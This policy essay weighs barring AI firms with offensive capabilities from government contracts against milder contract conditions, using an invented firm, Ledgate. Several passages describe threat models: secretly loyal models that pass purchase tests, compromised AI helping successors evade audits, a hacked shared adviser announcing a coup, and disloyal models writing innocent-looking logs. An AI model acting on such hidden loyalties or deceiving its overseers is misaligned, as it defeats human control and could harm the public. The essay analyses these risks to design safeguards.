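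The European Union's defence procurement directive, 2009/81/EC, lets a buyer exclude a firm that lacks "the reliability necessary to exclude risks to the security of the Member State". Its preamble lists product features as one possible source of such risks, and a refusal trained into a model is a product feature. A European defence ministry could therefore reject Claude for a targeting system on this ground without calling Anthropic an adversary or a manipulator.

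"Reliability" can be interpreted as broadly as "manipulate", and the directive lets the ministry rely on secret evidence. But this ground for exclusion applies only to the contract the ministry is awarding, and it creates no list that would bar the firm from other contracts. A firm that lost the targeting contract could still sell to the same ministry's hospitals, and other defence companies could keep using its model. This power would therefore be much less useful than FASCSA to an official who wanted to punish a critic.

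## The arguments for and against excluding holders

People who want to exclude firms with coercive or offensive AI worry that the firms' systems can do too much, whereas the Pentagon complained that Anthropic's would do too little. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some private firms hold AI capabilities that could coerce a state or its citizens.
2. Government contracts give these firms money, data, access to government systems and legal cover.
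3. Those benefits make abuse more likely, or more harmful when it happens.
4. Excluding the firms from contracts would reduce the danger.
5. No milder measure would reduce it as well.

If all five premises hold, governments should exclude holders. But "abuse" can mean that a firm turns its capability on the state or the public, or that a government uses what it buys to coerce its own citizens. Some of the premises are much stronger for one kind of abuse than for the other.

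Suppose Ledgate, the invented AI firm, bids for three contracts and would use the same underlying model for all of them. The health agency wants office software that drafts letters and minutes. The military command wants a system that analyses drone footage and phone data and suggests targets. It also wants autonomous agents that break into enemy networks and disable them.

### Whether a firm could coerce a state

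Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize power in an established democracy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Forethought considered such systems far beyond the AI of April 2025. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that AI has since come much closer to this level in cyber offence. There is less public evidence about its abilities in weapons design and political strategy.

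A coup may need less force than one would expect, though. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the report's lead author cites Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that military plotters win by convincing soldiers that everyone else has already gone along, for instance by capturing a radio station and announcing victory. Most soldiers, on Singh's account, want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. Davidson thinks the same could be true of an automated army. If a tenth of its systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, that tenth might be enough to carry out the coup.

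Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% but called the number "very made up". A firm with a model like Astra could probably shut down a poorly defended hospital today, but nobody has shown that it could bring down a government. The premise that a firm could use AI to coerce others is therefore much better supported for citizens than for states.

A legislator needs to know which of these dangers a ban is meant to address, because the ban would have drawbacks from its first day. Forethought argues that protections must be ready before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, since the necessary capabilities could arrive quickly. That is a good reason to adopt protections early when they have few drawbacks, but a weaker reason to make agencies give up their best suppliers.

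### What a contract gives the firm

Government money matters most to specialised defence firms. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), found that the US Army had combined its 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. In fiscal year 2025, Palantir took in $903 million in defence revenue, and Anduril, which makes autonomous drones and surveillance towers, took in $912 million. Both figures are far below Lockheed Martin's $76 billion, but in a typical year since 2016 Palantir's defence revenue grew by 54% and Anduril's by 143%. The prospect of more defence revenue also helps both firms raise private capital. Investors valued Anduril at $60 billion in 2026, twice its previous valuation.

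General-purpose laboratories need this money much less. Lauren Dailey, a former Pentagon procurement specialist, said in 2021 that the department was "not even an important minority buyer" in Silicon Valley, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Pentagon has spent more on AI since then, but the largest laboratories could still do without its money.

Some firms also gain political influence. The nine AI firms that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined increased their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. The Army has made executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab lieutenant colonels in its reserve, where they advise on AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts, but Toh and Ayoub suspect that their advice could still increase demand for their companies' products. Exclusion would weaken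 this influence but not end it, because firms can lobby without a contract.

The data and access a firm gains depend on where its system runs. Ledgate's analysis system would take in drone footage, phone locations and social media posts. If it ran on the command's own computers, Ledgate's staff might never see this data, just as Anthropic cannot reach a copy of Claude running on military systems. But Ledgate's model would still be inside the network, and the command might not notice if the model served someone else.

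The Pentagon has had trouble checking its suppliers. In 2022 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from Silicon Valley, reviewed how contractors were following the department's principles for responsible AI. It found that contractors left out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the department was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". In September 2025 an Army memo said a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other contractors had "critical deficiencies" because the Army could not control what users did or saw. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately.

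Very few contracts bring legal cover, but a company that attacks foreign gangs under the August 2026 presidential memorandum gets a reasonable argument that US hacking law does not apply to its approved operations. For a firm that wants to practise on real targets, this protection could be worth more than the fee.

### How the abuse would work

Forethought identifies three mechanisms, and only two of them depend on the government deploying AI systems.

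One of those two is secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve its owner but works for someone else. Ledgate's chief executive might replace most of the firm's engineers with AI systems that obey him. He could then order them to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model would pass the loyalty on to its successors. Years later the command would buy one of those successors, test it, find nothing wrong and put it to work. Tests at purchase might come too late, because the firm's compromised systems would already have worked hard to help the new one pass. Researchers have built models that conceal their aims, but in 2025 Forethought considered the deception in these models basic and easy to discover.

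A firm that wanted to put a model with a hidden loyalty into the military would need a contract to do it. But Davidson told the AXRP podcast that such a firm might be deterred for several reasons. Someone could invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. The firm would also have to get rid of incriminating training records. And general-purpose models probably won't control weapons directly, so the hidden loyalty would have to carry over into hundreds of specialised systems while military reviewers looked for flaws.

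A few people with exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's can use it for political strategy, propaganda or hacking. A laboratory's leaders have this access because they built the model, whether or not they sell it to the government. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its research and then its factories, and becomes enormously rich. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has his robots build thousands of small drones and seizes power. This plan doesn't require a government contract, so exclusion would not stop it. Exclusion might even make such a plan slightly harder to detect, because officials who do not use a firm's best model will know less about what it can do.

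The third mechanism is replacing people who could refuse an order. This usually benefits a head of state or a commander most. A president might insist that AI systems across the government put his directives first and carry out only minimal legal checks. Officials who objected would resign, and the systems would take over their work. According to Davidson, programming military robots to follow the commander in chief might even be legal under current law.

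The change could also come gradually. CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance* suggests that as systems improve, the human role may narrow from making judgments to overseeing the system and then to handling exceptions. At every stage, the supplier could simply be delivering what the customer ordered, without doing anything wrong.

### Whether the firm or the government is the likelier abuser

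In its 2026 post on government use of AI, Forethought worries mainly about the state. It accepts that companies pose a similar problem, but considers government a special case because of its size and its monopoly on legitimate violence. The slowness of large bureaucracies has always limited what leaders can do. AI could remove much of that slowness, and cheap data processing could let a government prosecute its political enemies on an unprecedented scale. Legislators often lack the access and technical knowledge to notice such misuse, and suppliers that keep no usage data are no better able to detect it.

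Davidson's comparison of companies and presidents on the AXRP podcast is more even. A company has exclusive access to its own models, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in a laboratory's work to get such access. But a company must hide any disloyalty it builds into its models and could face ruin if someone finds it, while a president can openly demand loyal systems and claim legitimate authority for every step.

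The state is more likely than the firm to abuse AI for surveillance and political prosecution, because it already has the police and the prosecutors. A hidden flaw in a delivered system is more likely to be the firm's doing, since the firm knows much more than the buyer about how it trained the model. Procurement officials will worry more about the firm because they work for the state.

Exclusion could in theory also protect citizens from the state, since a government cannot misuse AI it does not have. But this protection is very indirect. A health agency would lose its office software in order to keep surveillance tools from the police, who might build their own. The ban would also exclude laboratories that refuse abusive requests. Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) argues that if the public finds mass surveillance or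 autonomous warfare unacceptable, it should pass laws restricting those activities. Such laws would be more direct and would apply however the government obtained the system.

### What exclusion would change

#### The firm keeps its capability

A firm excluded from government contracts would still have its model, staff and commercial customers. Supporters of exclusion can reply that they want to keep the firm's systems out of the places where a hidden loyalty would do the most harm, and to deny the firm legal cover for attacks, and that they never expected to disarm it. This is a good reply, because exclusion would do both. Exclusion could also shrink a specialised firm that depends on defence revenue, unless the firm replaced that revenue by selling to worse customers abroad.

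#### The state loses defensive tools

Attackers will use the best models they can get, so a government that refused to buy from holders would have to defend its networks with weaker tools than its attackers use. Forethought instead recommends giving powerful cyber AI to the people who secure critical systems, including those of governments, before it is released more widely.

The most serious drawback of exclusion may be that it is hard to exempt defensive work. The same models do offensive and defensive work, so an exception would readmit most of the firms the rule was meant to keep out.

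#### The state loses influence over the firm

Contracts can require audits and reports. Forethought considers them a particularly promising way to divide power between AI firms and governments, because each side could veto especially dangerous projects. A government that excludes a firm gives up these contractual powers over it. It could impose the same duties by law, but only if the legislature acted.

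The counterargument is that a customer that depends on a supplier has little influence over it to lose. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 on Palantir's Maven Smart System. Start-ups that look like alternatives may not be, since Saildrone and Shield AI, which make unmanned boats and drones, rely on Palantir for key components. The military has also obtained Claude through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. An agency that thinks it has four suppliers may therefore lose all four when one fails. Similarly, the Pentagon left maintenance of its F-35 fighter to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and has since struggled to oversee repairs and control costs.

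The risk of dependence is one argument for exclusion. A government can credibly threaten to stop buying from a firm only before it comes to rely on that firm, so a late ban will cost much more than an early one. But a dependent agency is also in trouble if its supplier goes bankrupt or doubles its prices, so agencies should avoid relying on any single firm, including one with no dangerous capabilities.

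#### Someone else fills the gap

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and Anthropic carried on the work after Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract. In 2026 OpenAI agreed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, according to City AM's *The US just blacklisted an AI company. Is yours next?* OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that the deal kept the limits Anthropic had fought for, but its wording relied on existing law where Anthropic had wanted explicit prohibitions. Google, Nvidia, SpaceX and others also signed agreements that spring to put their AI on classified networks.

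These examples are good evidence that excluding one firm achieves little, but they don't show what would happen if a rule covered every holder. Such a rule would bar OpenAI and Google along with Anthropic. The government would then have to use weaker models, download open-weight ones or build its own.

Building its own AI systems could be the most dangerous of these choices for a government. Forethought warns that a single centralised project would raise the risk of a coup. No rival of similar skill could check the project's models for hidden loyalties, and one flaw could affect every AI system the military used. With no competitors, the project would also have less reason to share its best capabilities with outsiders.

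Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a very carefully designed central project could be safer than the current arrangement, in which little constrains the laboratories, though he would prefer several regulated laboratories. A government that had just banned all its leading suppliers would be building its own systems in a hurry, which makes careful design less likely. The ban might therefore replace a modest risk from several firms with a larger one inside the state.

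#### Rivals abroad do not abstain

Davidson describes refusing to sell AI to autocracies as a delaying tactic, because China will eventually develop powerful systems and sell them. A democracy that stopped buying from its own laboratories would not slow China down either. Forethought's 2026 post proposes many new restrictions on government AI. It acknowledges that some may slow adoption and favours those that reduce capability only slightly, because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

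This objection is serious for a ban on military tools but barely applies to a ban on office software. The same competition also creates some of the danger. Forethought expects fear of falling behind to push militaries into deploying AI before they have tested it properly, which is when a hidden loyalty or a badly designed chain of command would be easiest to miss. The rivalry with China is therefore a reason to keep buying AI, but it does little to justify buying it without checks.

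#### Officials can turn exclusion against critics

The Anthropic case is the obvious warning against exclusion, though the two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had retaliated. Much of the harm came quickly. Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* describes private companies moving away from Anthropic's tools within days, before the Pentagon had made clear which law it was using. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, argues that the Pentagon could have just ended its contract, and that by designating the company instead, it set a precedent for dictating how private firms operate. The Miami Herald opinion article *From oversight to coercion* claims more broadly that authoritarian governments are using AI safety to make technology companies obey them.

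Supporters of exclusion could answer that they want a different process, with a published test, an independent body to apply it and a right of appeal. Those safeguards would have prevented much of what happened to Anthropic. They would work less well in a ban on possession, because every leading laboratory would fail the test. The government could not exclude them all, so it would have to grant waivers. A laboratory that needed a new waiver every year would hesitate to criticise the officials who issue them.

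### Whether a milder measure would work as well

Forethought describes the dangers of these firms in more detail than most supporters of exclusion do, but does not recommend barring them from contracts. It recommends that developers train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help insert hidden loyalties. It also recommends that independent auditors examine the models and their training data, that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that militaries buy from several independent developers. Davidson suggests that two laboratories could audit each other's models, or that one company's model could control a robot while another's could shut it down.

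Harsher critics of the industry also do not propose excluding holders. Toh and Ayoub want more independent testing, statutory safeguards and the right to obtain the data needed to audit commercial systems. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* calls for technical review bodies with security clearances to check that the safeguards promised in a contract work in classified systems.

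Supporters of exclusion can fairly reply that governments have not implemented most of these measures, and that the United States has been moving in the opposite direction. Defense Secretary Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of major weapons systems. The Pentagon also relied on Scale AI, one of its language model suppliers, to develop its framework for testing such models. Even a careful auditor would miss a hidden loyalty that nobody yet knows how to detect. If the only alternative to excluding a firm is trusting it blindly, exclusion looks sensible.

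That is the best argument for the fifth premise, but it supports a narrower rule than the conclusion requires. It gives the command a reason to refuse any model it cannot check when a hidden fault in the model could kill people. That reason applies equally to a model from a firm that has never done offensive cyber work, and it does not apply to software that drafts minutes, even if a holder sells it. The argument also assumes that the government lacks staff who can test models, but without them it cannot tell which firms hold dangerous models and so should be banned.

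### The three contracts

#### Office software

The case for exclusion is weakest here. The health agency's contract would bring Ledgate some money but no legal cover for attacks and no role in choosing targets. The agency holds sensitive medical data, but so does any supplier of office software, and ordinary security rules already address that. Barring Ledgate would make patients wait longer for their letters without depriving the firm of its model.

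Office software could become dangerous if nearly every official used the same product. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. A group of officers hacks it and has it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The adviser serves the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account, but it can give each listener a different announcement. The government can protect itself by not letting one product advise everyone. It would need this protection even if Ledgate had never built a cyber tool, because the plotters in the scenario are the government's own officers.

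#### Intelligence analysis

A system that suggests targets has a great deal of influence even if an officer makes every final decision. Toh and Ayoub describe "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment, which gets worse under time pressure. They also cite Bloomberg's 2024 report that Maven's tools correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% in snow, while soldiers were right 84% of the time. Newer systems may well do better, but errors on that scale would make sabotage easy to hide, because analysts might blame the weather if Ledgate's model consistently overlooked one group's vehicles.

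Secret loyalty is therefore a reasonable fear in this contract. Ledgate's other business is somewhat relevant to it, because a model that can break into networks is more dangerous inside a classified network than a model that can only label images. But the command could deal with that danger by buying a narrower model, from Ledgate or anyone else. Toh and Ayoub want Congress to set up a commission to study, among other things, whether models built only for the military would reduce the risks of mixing commercial and military uses.

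The command itself is the other danger. SKYNET, an American intelligence programme that used phone records from Pakistan to look for terrorists, wrongly identified a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because his reporting took him to places where militants were active. The government put him on a watch list. This did not require a disloyal supplier, and excluding Ledgate would not prevent a similar case. The command should refuse Ledgate's system if it cannot test or replace it, and Congress should separately limit how analysts may use the results.

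#### Autonomous cyber attack

Every premise applies most strongly to this contract. Ledgate's capability is plainly offensive, and the government would be paying the firm to improve it on real targets. If Ledgate ran the agents itself, the contract could also give it legal cover and some knowledge of what the government planned to attack. Few people would be in a position to refuse an improper order. Ledgate could also hide its own attack among the approved ones.

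Exclusion would also achieve more here than in the other two contracts, because Ledgate would lose the legal cover and the practice, and no commercial customer could provide either. The objections about foreign rivals and scarce operators still apply, but the state could partly answer them by buying the tools and having its own officers run them. It would have to test the tools for hidden functions, which is difficult, but it would control when and where they ran.

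A rule that kept private firms from carrying out attacks would provide most of this benefit. It would apply to every bidder, whatever its other capabilities, and Ledgate could still sell office software to the health agency. To justify barring Ledgate from that contract too, supporters of exclusion would have to show that the agency's money makes Ledgate's attacks significantly more likely or more harmful. They might be able to show this for a small firm that used a civilian contract to keep its attack business running, but almost certainly not for a large laboratory with millions of other customers.

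## Contract conditions that stop short of exclusion

A government can stop Ledgate, the hypothetical AI firm, from carrying out attacks without barring it from federal work. The military command can write that limit into its contract for cyber tools and also require testing, security measures and reporting. Agencies can adopt such conditions faster than Congress can pass a ban, and tailor them to a particular purchase. But the conditions work only if officials will enforce them against a supplier they need, and most conditions do little to protect the public from the agency itself.

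### Separating suppliers from operators

The command could have Ledgate deliver and maintain the tools while government personnel run every operation. Ledgate would then not gain the legal cover or the practice that come from carrying out attacks. Access controls can enforce most of this division of work. The tools would run on the command's network, only officers would hold the credentials that start an operation, and Ledgate's maintenance accounts could not connect to outside systems.

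The separation can break down when officers rely on Ledgate staff for help. An officer who doesn't understand a tool will ask the Ledgate engineer at the next desk what to do, and if that happens in every operation, the engineer is effectively running the operations. AI agents make this worse, because the officer may type only the name of a target and leave the rest to a system that Ledgate designed and updates. The command could test whether Ledgate has become an operator by holding regular exercises with none of the firm's staff in the building and seeing whether its own officers can finish them.

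### Government-hosted copies with controlled updates

A contract can require that the agency's copy of the model run on government computers. This keeps the supplier from cutting off access or reading what officials type, and lets the agency decide when to accept an update. To enforce the condition, the agency can record a digital fingerprint of the model file it tested and regularly compare it with the fingerprint of the file in use. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different fingerprint.

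In March 2026, the General Services Administration proposed rules on model updates in a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Before retiring a model, the contractor would have to make a "reasonable effort" to let the agency try the new version alongside the old one, for 30 days if the change was major and 15 if it was minor. It would also have seven days to tell the government about any change it identified that materially weakened the model's safety limits in ways that affected lawful use. Thirty days is probably enough to check a model that summarises claims, but it is very short for one that suggests targets.

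A matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has altered the file since the test. If the model had a hidden loyalty from the start, the fingerprint would still match. An agency that delays updates also delays repairs to security flaws, and its copy is one more place from which the model could be stolen. The supplier can no longer notice abuse or withdraw the model to stop it.

Hosting also takes a lot of hardware. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure as part of a $350 billion package that depends on budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority. The House's budget resolution left room for only $60 billion of that package, and the Senate had not adopted one by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

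The government also needs the right to repair what it hosts. The military has long argued with manufacturers over repairs to ordinary equipment, and both chambers' defence bills for 2027 would let the services do more repairs themselves. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that the House Armed Services Committee chair doubts major reforms will survive the negotiations. An AI supplier would have even more reason to resist, because repairing a model can mean retraining it.

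### Several independent suppliers

Buying from several firms protects an agency against a supplier that fails, refuses or turns out to have a hidden fault. The protection is weaker if the suppliers are likely to fail together.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. If there is also a 2% chance of a single event that stops all three, such as the collapse of their shared cloud host, the chance of losing every supplier rises to 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.000125), or about 2%, roughly 160 times higher.

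Each additional supplier can also leak its capability. If each has a 5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of three suppliers will do so that year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

| Number of suppliers | All fail (independent causes only) | All fail (with a 2% shared cause) | At least one leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% | 14.3% |

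When a shared cause can make all the suppliers fail at once, a second supplier is very valuable but a third adds almost nothing, and each added supplier raises the risk of a leak. The agency would do better to spend the money for a third supplier on removing the shared cause, for instance by keeping its two suppliers on different clouds.

The leak figures overstate the problem for office software. OpenAI and Google would have their general models, and thieves might steal them, whether or not a health agency bought access. The figures apply in full when the government pays firms to build something they would not otherwise have, such as a model trained for cyber attacks. For such tools, two suppliers may well be better than three.

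To enforce independence between suppliers, an agency has to know which AI systems their products use. The military obtained Claude through both Palantir and Amazon, so having two contracts would not have protected it if Claude had failed. GSA's March draft would have helped, because it required contractors to disclose every AI system they used on the contract within 30 days of the award and to give 30 days' notice before adding a new AI provider.

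### Conflict-of-interest limits

In the August 2026 programme against foreign cybercriminals, a company that proposes targets has an interest in more operations, and disclosing its commercial agreements does not remove that interest. A stronger condition would bar a company from attacking targets it proposed, or set a fixed fee regardless of the number of operations. Similarly, a firm that designs an agency's tests for AI models should not also sell it models. The Pentagon's arrangement with Scale AI would have broken this rule.

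These limits fail when few firms have the necessary skill, because an agency with no alternative will be tempted to waive them. They also don't address conflicts of interest within the government. Democrats investigating federal contracts have pointed to money going to companies linked with the President's family, particularly from the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House*. Representative Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants to examine whether the Pentagon showed favouritism in awarding contracts, as Crowell & Moring's *Pentagon Oversight* (2026) explains.

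### Logs and outside audit

Good records can expose misuse by the supplier or the customer. Under GSA's March draft, an AI system had to summarise the steps between a request and its answer, including decision points, the choice of model and the sources consulted. The contractor had to log each time a person viewed government data. Agencies could also run their own automated tests at any time and keep the questions secret, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass.

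A model's summary of its own work is weak evidence, since a disloyal model would write one that looked innocent. Records from outside the model, such as network traffic and the files it opened, are much harder for it to fake. These logs also need protection from the people they might incriminate. The contract could require a copy to be sent immediately to the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, so that neither Ledgate nor the unit using the model could change the logs undetected.

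Auditors need access as well as records. Under GSA's revised draft of June 2026, contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That is reasonable for software that drafts letters, but it would be a serious mistake for a model inside a weapons system, because an auditor looking for hidden loyalties without the weights can only prompt the model and examine its outputs. The command could require Ledgate to let cleared inspectors examine the weights in a secure room.

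The companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed to hire external auditors, committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the same date, CNA reports. They also agreed to announce how they will ensure that models do not access other systems "in unexpected ways". An agency could write these promises into its contracts so that breaking them would have consequences.

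The government would still need staff who can interpret an audit, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Incident reporting

Victims of an AI intrusion may not know that it happened, so they depend on the firm to report it. GSA's March draft required contractors to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours of discovering it, provide daily updates until they resolved it, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days.

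The 2026 intrusions by AI agents suggest two weaknesses in such a rule. First, Anthropic found its first cases only by reviewing past test runs, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't pressure a firm to look. The contract should therefore require regular searches as well as prompt reports. Second, Google confirmed its model's intrusions about four months after they happened. A company required to keep logs for only 90 days could have deleted them before the public learned of the intrusions.

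The March draft also took its definition of an incident from federal information security law, which fits a break-in much better than a model that starts giving slanted advice. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would create a wider incident register for the military, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are worth including because they show what might go wrong before anyone is hurt. But a firm that expects punishment will hide them, so agencies should treat prompt reports leniently.

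### Security and staff vetting

Requirements for background checks and secure premises address theft and disloyal employees. The government already knows how to enforce them through clearances and inspections, but small firms may struggle to wait the 18 months that Anthropic's clearance took.

The main problem with a general-purpose laboratory is that it often sells the government the same model it sells to everyone else. Ledgate might put its military team in a guarded building but also store the weights in a commercial data centre that uncleared engineers could reach, and a thief would target the data centre. The security terms would therefore have to cover every place where Ledgate stores the weights, and a laboratory with many other customers might refuse such terms or charge heavily for them.

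Vetting also covers only people, not an AI agent that writes part of the next model. Because it is meant to find people who might betray the government, it offers little protection against officials who give improper orders. An engineer likely to object to such an order might even look like a security risk.

### Bonds

Under the White House memorandum of August 2026, a company that breaks its contract can forfeit a bond of at least $1 million.

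A penalty deters a calculating firm only if *p* × *L* > *G*, where *p* is the chance that someone detects the breach, *L* is everything the firm would then lose, and *G* is what it gains by cheating. Suppose a small cyber firm copies files from a gang's server during an approved operation and secretly sells them to a bank, while a large laboratory secretly trains its next model on material from its operations. The figures below are illustrative except the bond, which is the memorandum's minimum.

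| | Small cyber firm | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the breach (*G*) | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Chance of detection (*p*) | 30% | 30% |
| Bond | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss from the bond alone | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Future government profits lost if caught | $4 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss in total (*p* × *L*) | $1.5 million | $6.3 million |
| Deterred? | Yes, but not by the bond alone | No |

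To deter the laboratory, the total loss would have to exceed $50 million ÷ 0.3, or about $167 million. The laboratory already stands to lose $20 million in profits from government work, so the bond would need to be about $147 million. The memorandum sets only a minimum, so officials could demand that much, but a small firm could not pay it. Officials should scale the bond to the firm's size and to what it could gain.

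A laboratory might also fear losing its commercial customers. If exposure would cost it $1 billion in profits from them, its expected loss would be over $300 million, and it would comply without any bond. But customers can leave only if they find out, and the government may want to keep the whole operation secret.

The bond is more useful against a small firm than the table suggests. A firm with few assets could declare bankruptcy and escape most other penalties, but it would already have handed over the bond.

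The memorandum's public text has no scale of penalties, so a company could forfeit as much for a late report as for a deliberate attack on a hospital. The lack of a scale also weakens the duty to stop and notify the government when an operation goes too far. If an honest report costs $1 million, fewer firms will make one, and *p* will fall. The operating procedures should allow partial forfeiture, and should require no forfeiture when a firm promptly reports an accident that it took reasonable care to prevent. A bond can give an AI agent's owners a reason to spend more on controls, though it will not deter the agent itself.

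### Termination with continued access

An agency that cannot manage without Ledgate cannot credibly threaten to drop it. A contract can make the threat more credible by requiring Ledgate to keep providing the same model at the same price for a fixed period after termination. When the Trump administration cut ties with Anthropic, it gave agencies six months to stop using the company's products, according to Pham's *The Government's Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models while the two sides fought in court. Anthropic had offered to help with the move, but another supplier might not.

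GSA's March draft would have made it easier for agencies to leave a contractor by requiring contractors to let them export their data in open formats, complete enough to rebuild in another system. The government would also have owned any version of the model adapted for it, but the contractor would have kept the underlying model, and the government's licence would have ended with the contract. If the health agency had spent two years adapting Ledgate's model to medical claims, it would have owned the changes but been unable to run them after the contract ended.

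Ledgate could instead leave a copy of the model with a third party, which would release it to the agency if Ledgate went bankrupt or withdrew service. That creates another copy that could be stolen. If the agency is leaving because it suspects a hidden fault, it has to stop using the model at once and turn to its second supplier, so continued access would not help.

### The GSA clause and "any lawful" use

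Many of these conditions require the supplier to be careful. Usage terms set out what the government may do with the model, and in 2026 agencies often tried to keep limits on their use to a minimum.

GSA published its draft clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on March 6, 2026. It used the comment process for updating its schedule contracts, which left much less time for objections than ordinary rulemaking, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). The draft required contractors to grant an irrevocable licence, lasting the length of the contract, to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and it overrode the supplier's commercial terms.

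The draft also stated that the ban on refusals did not require contractors to retrain a model or change its weights. Ledgate would have had to remove a separate filter that blocked certain requests, but could perhaps have kept a refusal trained into the model. It is unclear from the text how that refusal would be consistent with the ban. Individual agencies could have agreed different licence terms with a supplier when placing an order, although a supplier with little bargaining power might not have been able to insist on them.

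Americans for Responsible Innovation conceded in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) that an "any lawful use" standard may sound reasonable, but expressed "grave concerns" about the changes. There is a good argument for the standard, since elected legislators, not suppliers, should decide what the government may do. But legislators have not yet considered many of the things AI makes possible. An official could lawfully buy location data about a city's residents, and Ledgate's model could turn it into a list of everyone who attended a protest. The licence was also irrevocable, so Ledgate could not have withdrawn the model after discovering this.

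GSA backed down in June with a revision that limited the government's licence to the purposes and work described in the contract, and to the model's commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring. Under that wording, a health agency that bought a claims summariser could not use it to look for immigration offences unless the contract covered such work. But an agency could still describe the work very broadly. The final clause has been in effect since October 19.

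### What Google and OpenAI accepted

The Pentagon kept the demand that GSA's June revision had dropped and that Anthropic had refused.

In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon put its Gemini model to "all lawful use", including in classified settings, Axios reports. Citing The Information, Axios adds that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Nvidia, SpaceX and others also signed agreements that spring, presumably on similar terms, since Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "all lawful uses" term.

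Google and OpenAI claim the same red lines as Anthropic, against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google's version allows either with "appropriate human oversight". Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that his company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If the reported terms are accurate, he is right about the contract, since the government can ask Google to change the limits.

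OpenAI's position looks stronger because it can build a limit into the model instead of having to win an argument about the contract. But the D.C. Circuit accepted this kind of control as a supply chain risk in Anthropic's case. OpenAI may lose that discretion once the model refuses something the Pentagon wants.

### Limits in statute

A statute could restrict the government's use of AI regardless of which firm supplied it or whether the government built it. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act of 2026 partly in response to the Anthropic dispute. It would ban AI-aided mass surveillance of Americans, lethal force by AI without human input, and the use of AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon independently, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*.

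Slotkin argues that the dispute might not have happened if these limits had already been law. She is probably partly right. The Pentagon told Anthropic that its guidelines already prohibited both disputed uses, and a company could more easily trust a statute than guidelines that the Pentagon can rewrite. But the Pentagon also objected on principle to a supplier that reserved the right to refuse lawful work. A laboratory that accepted Slotkin's limits might still object to some other use later.

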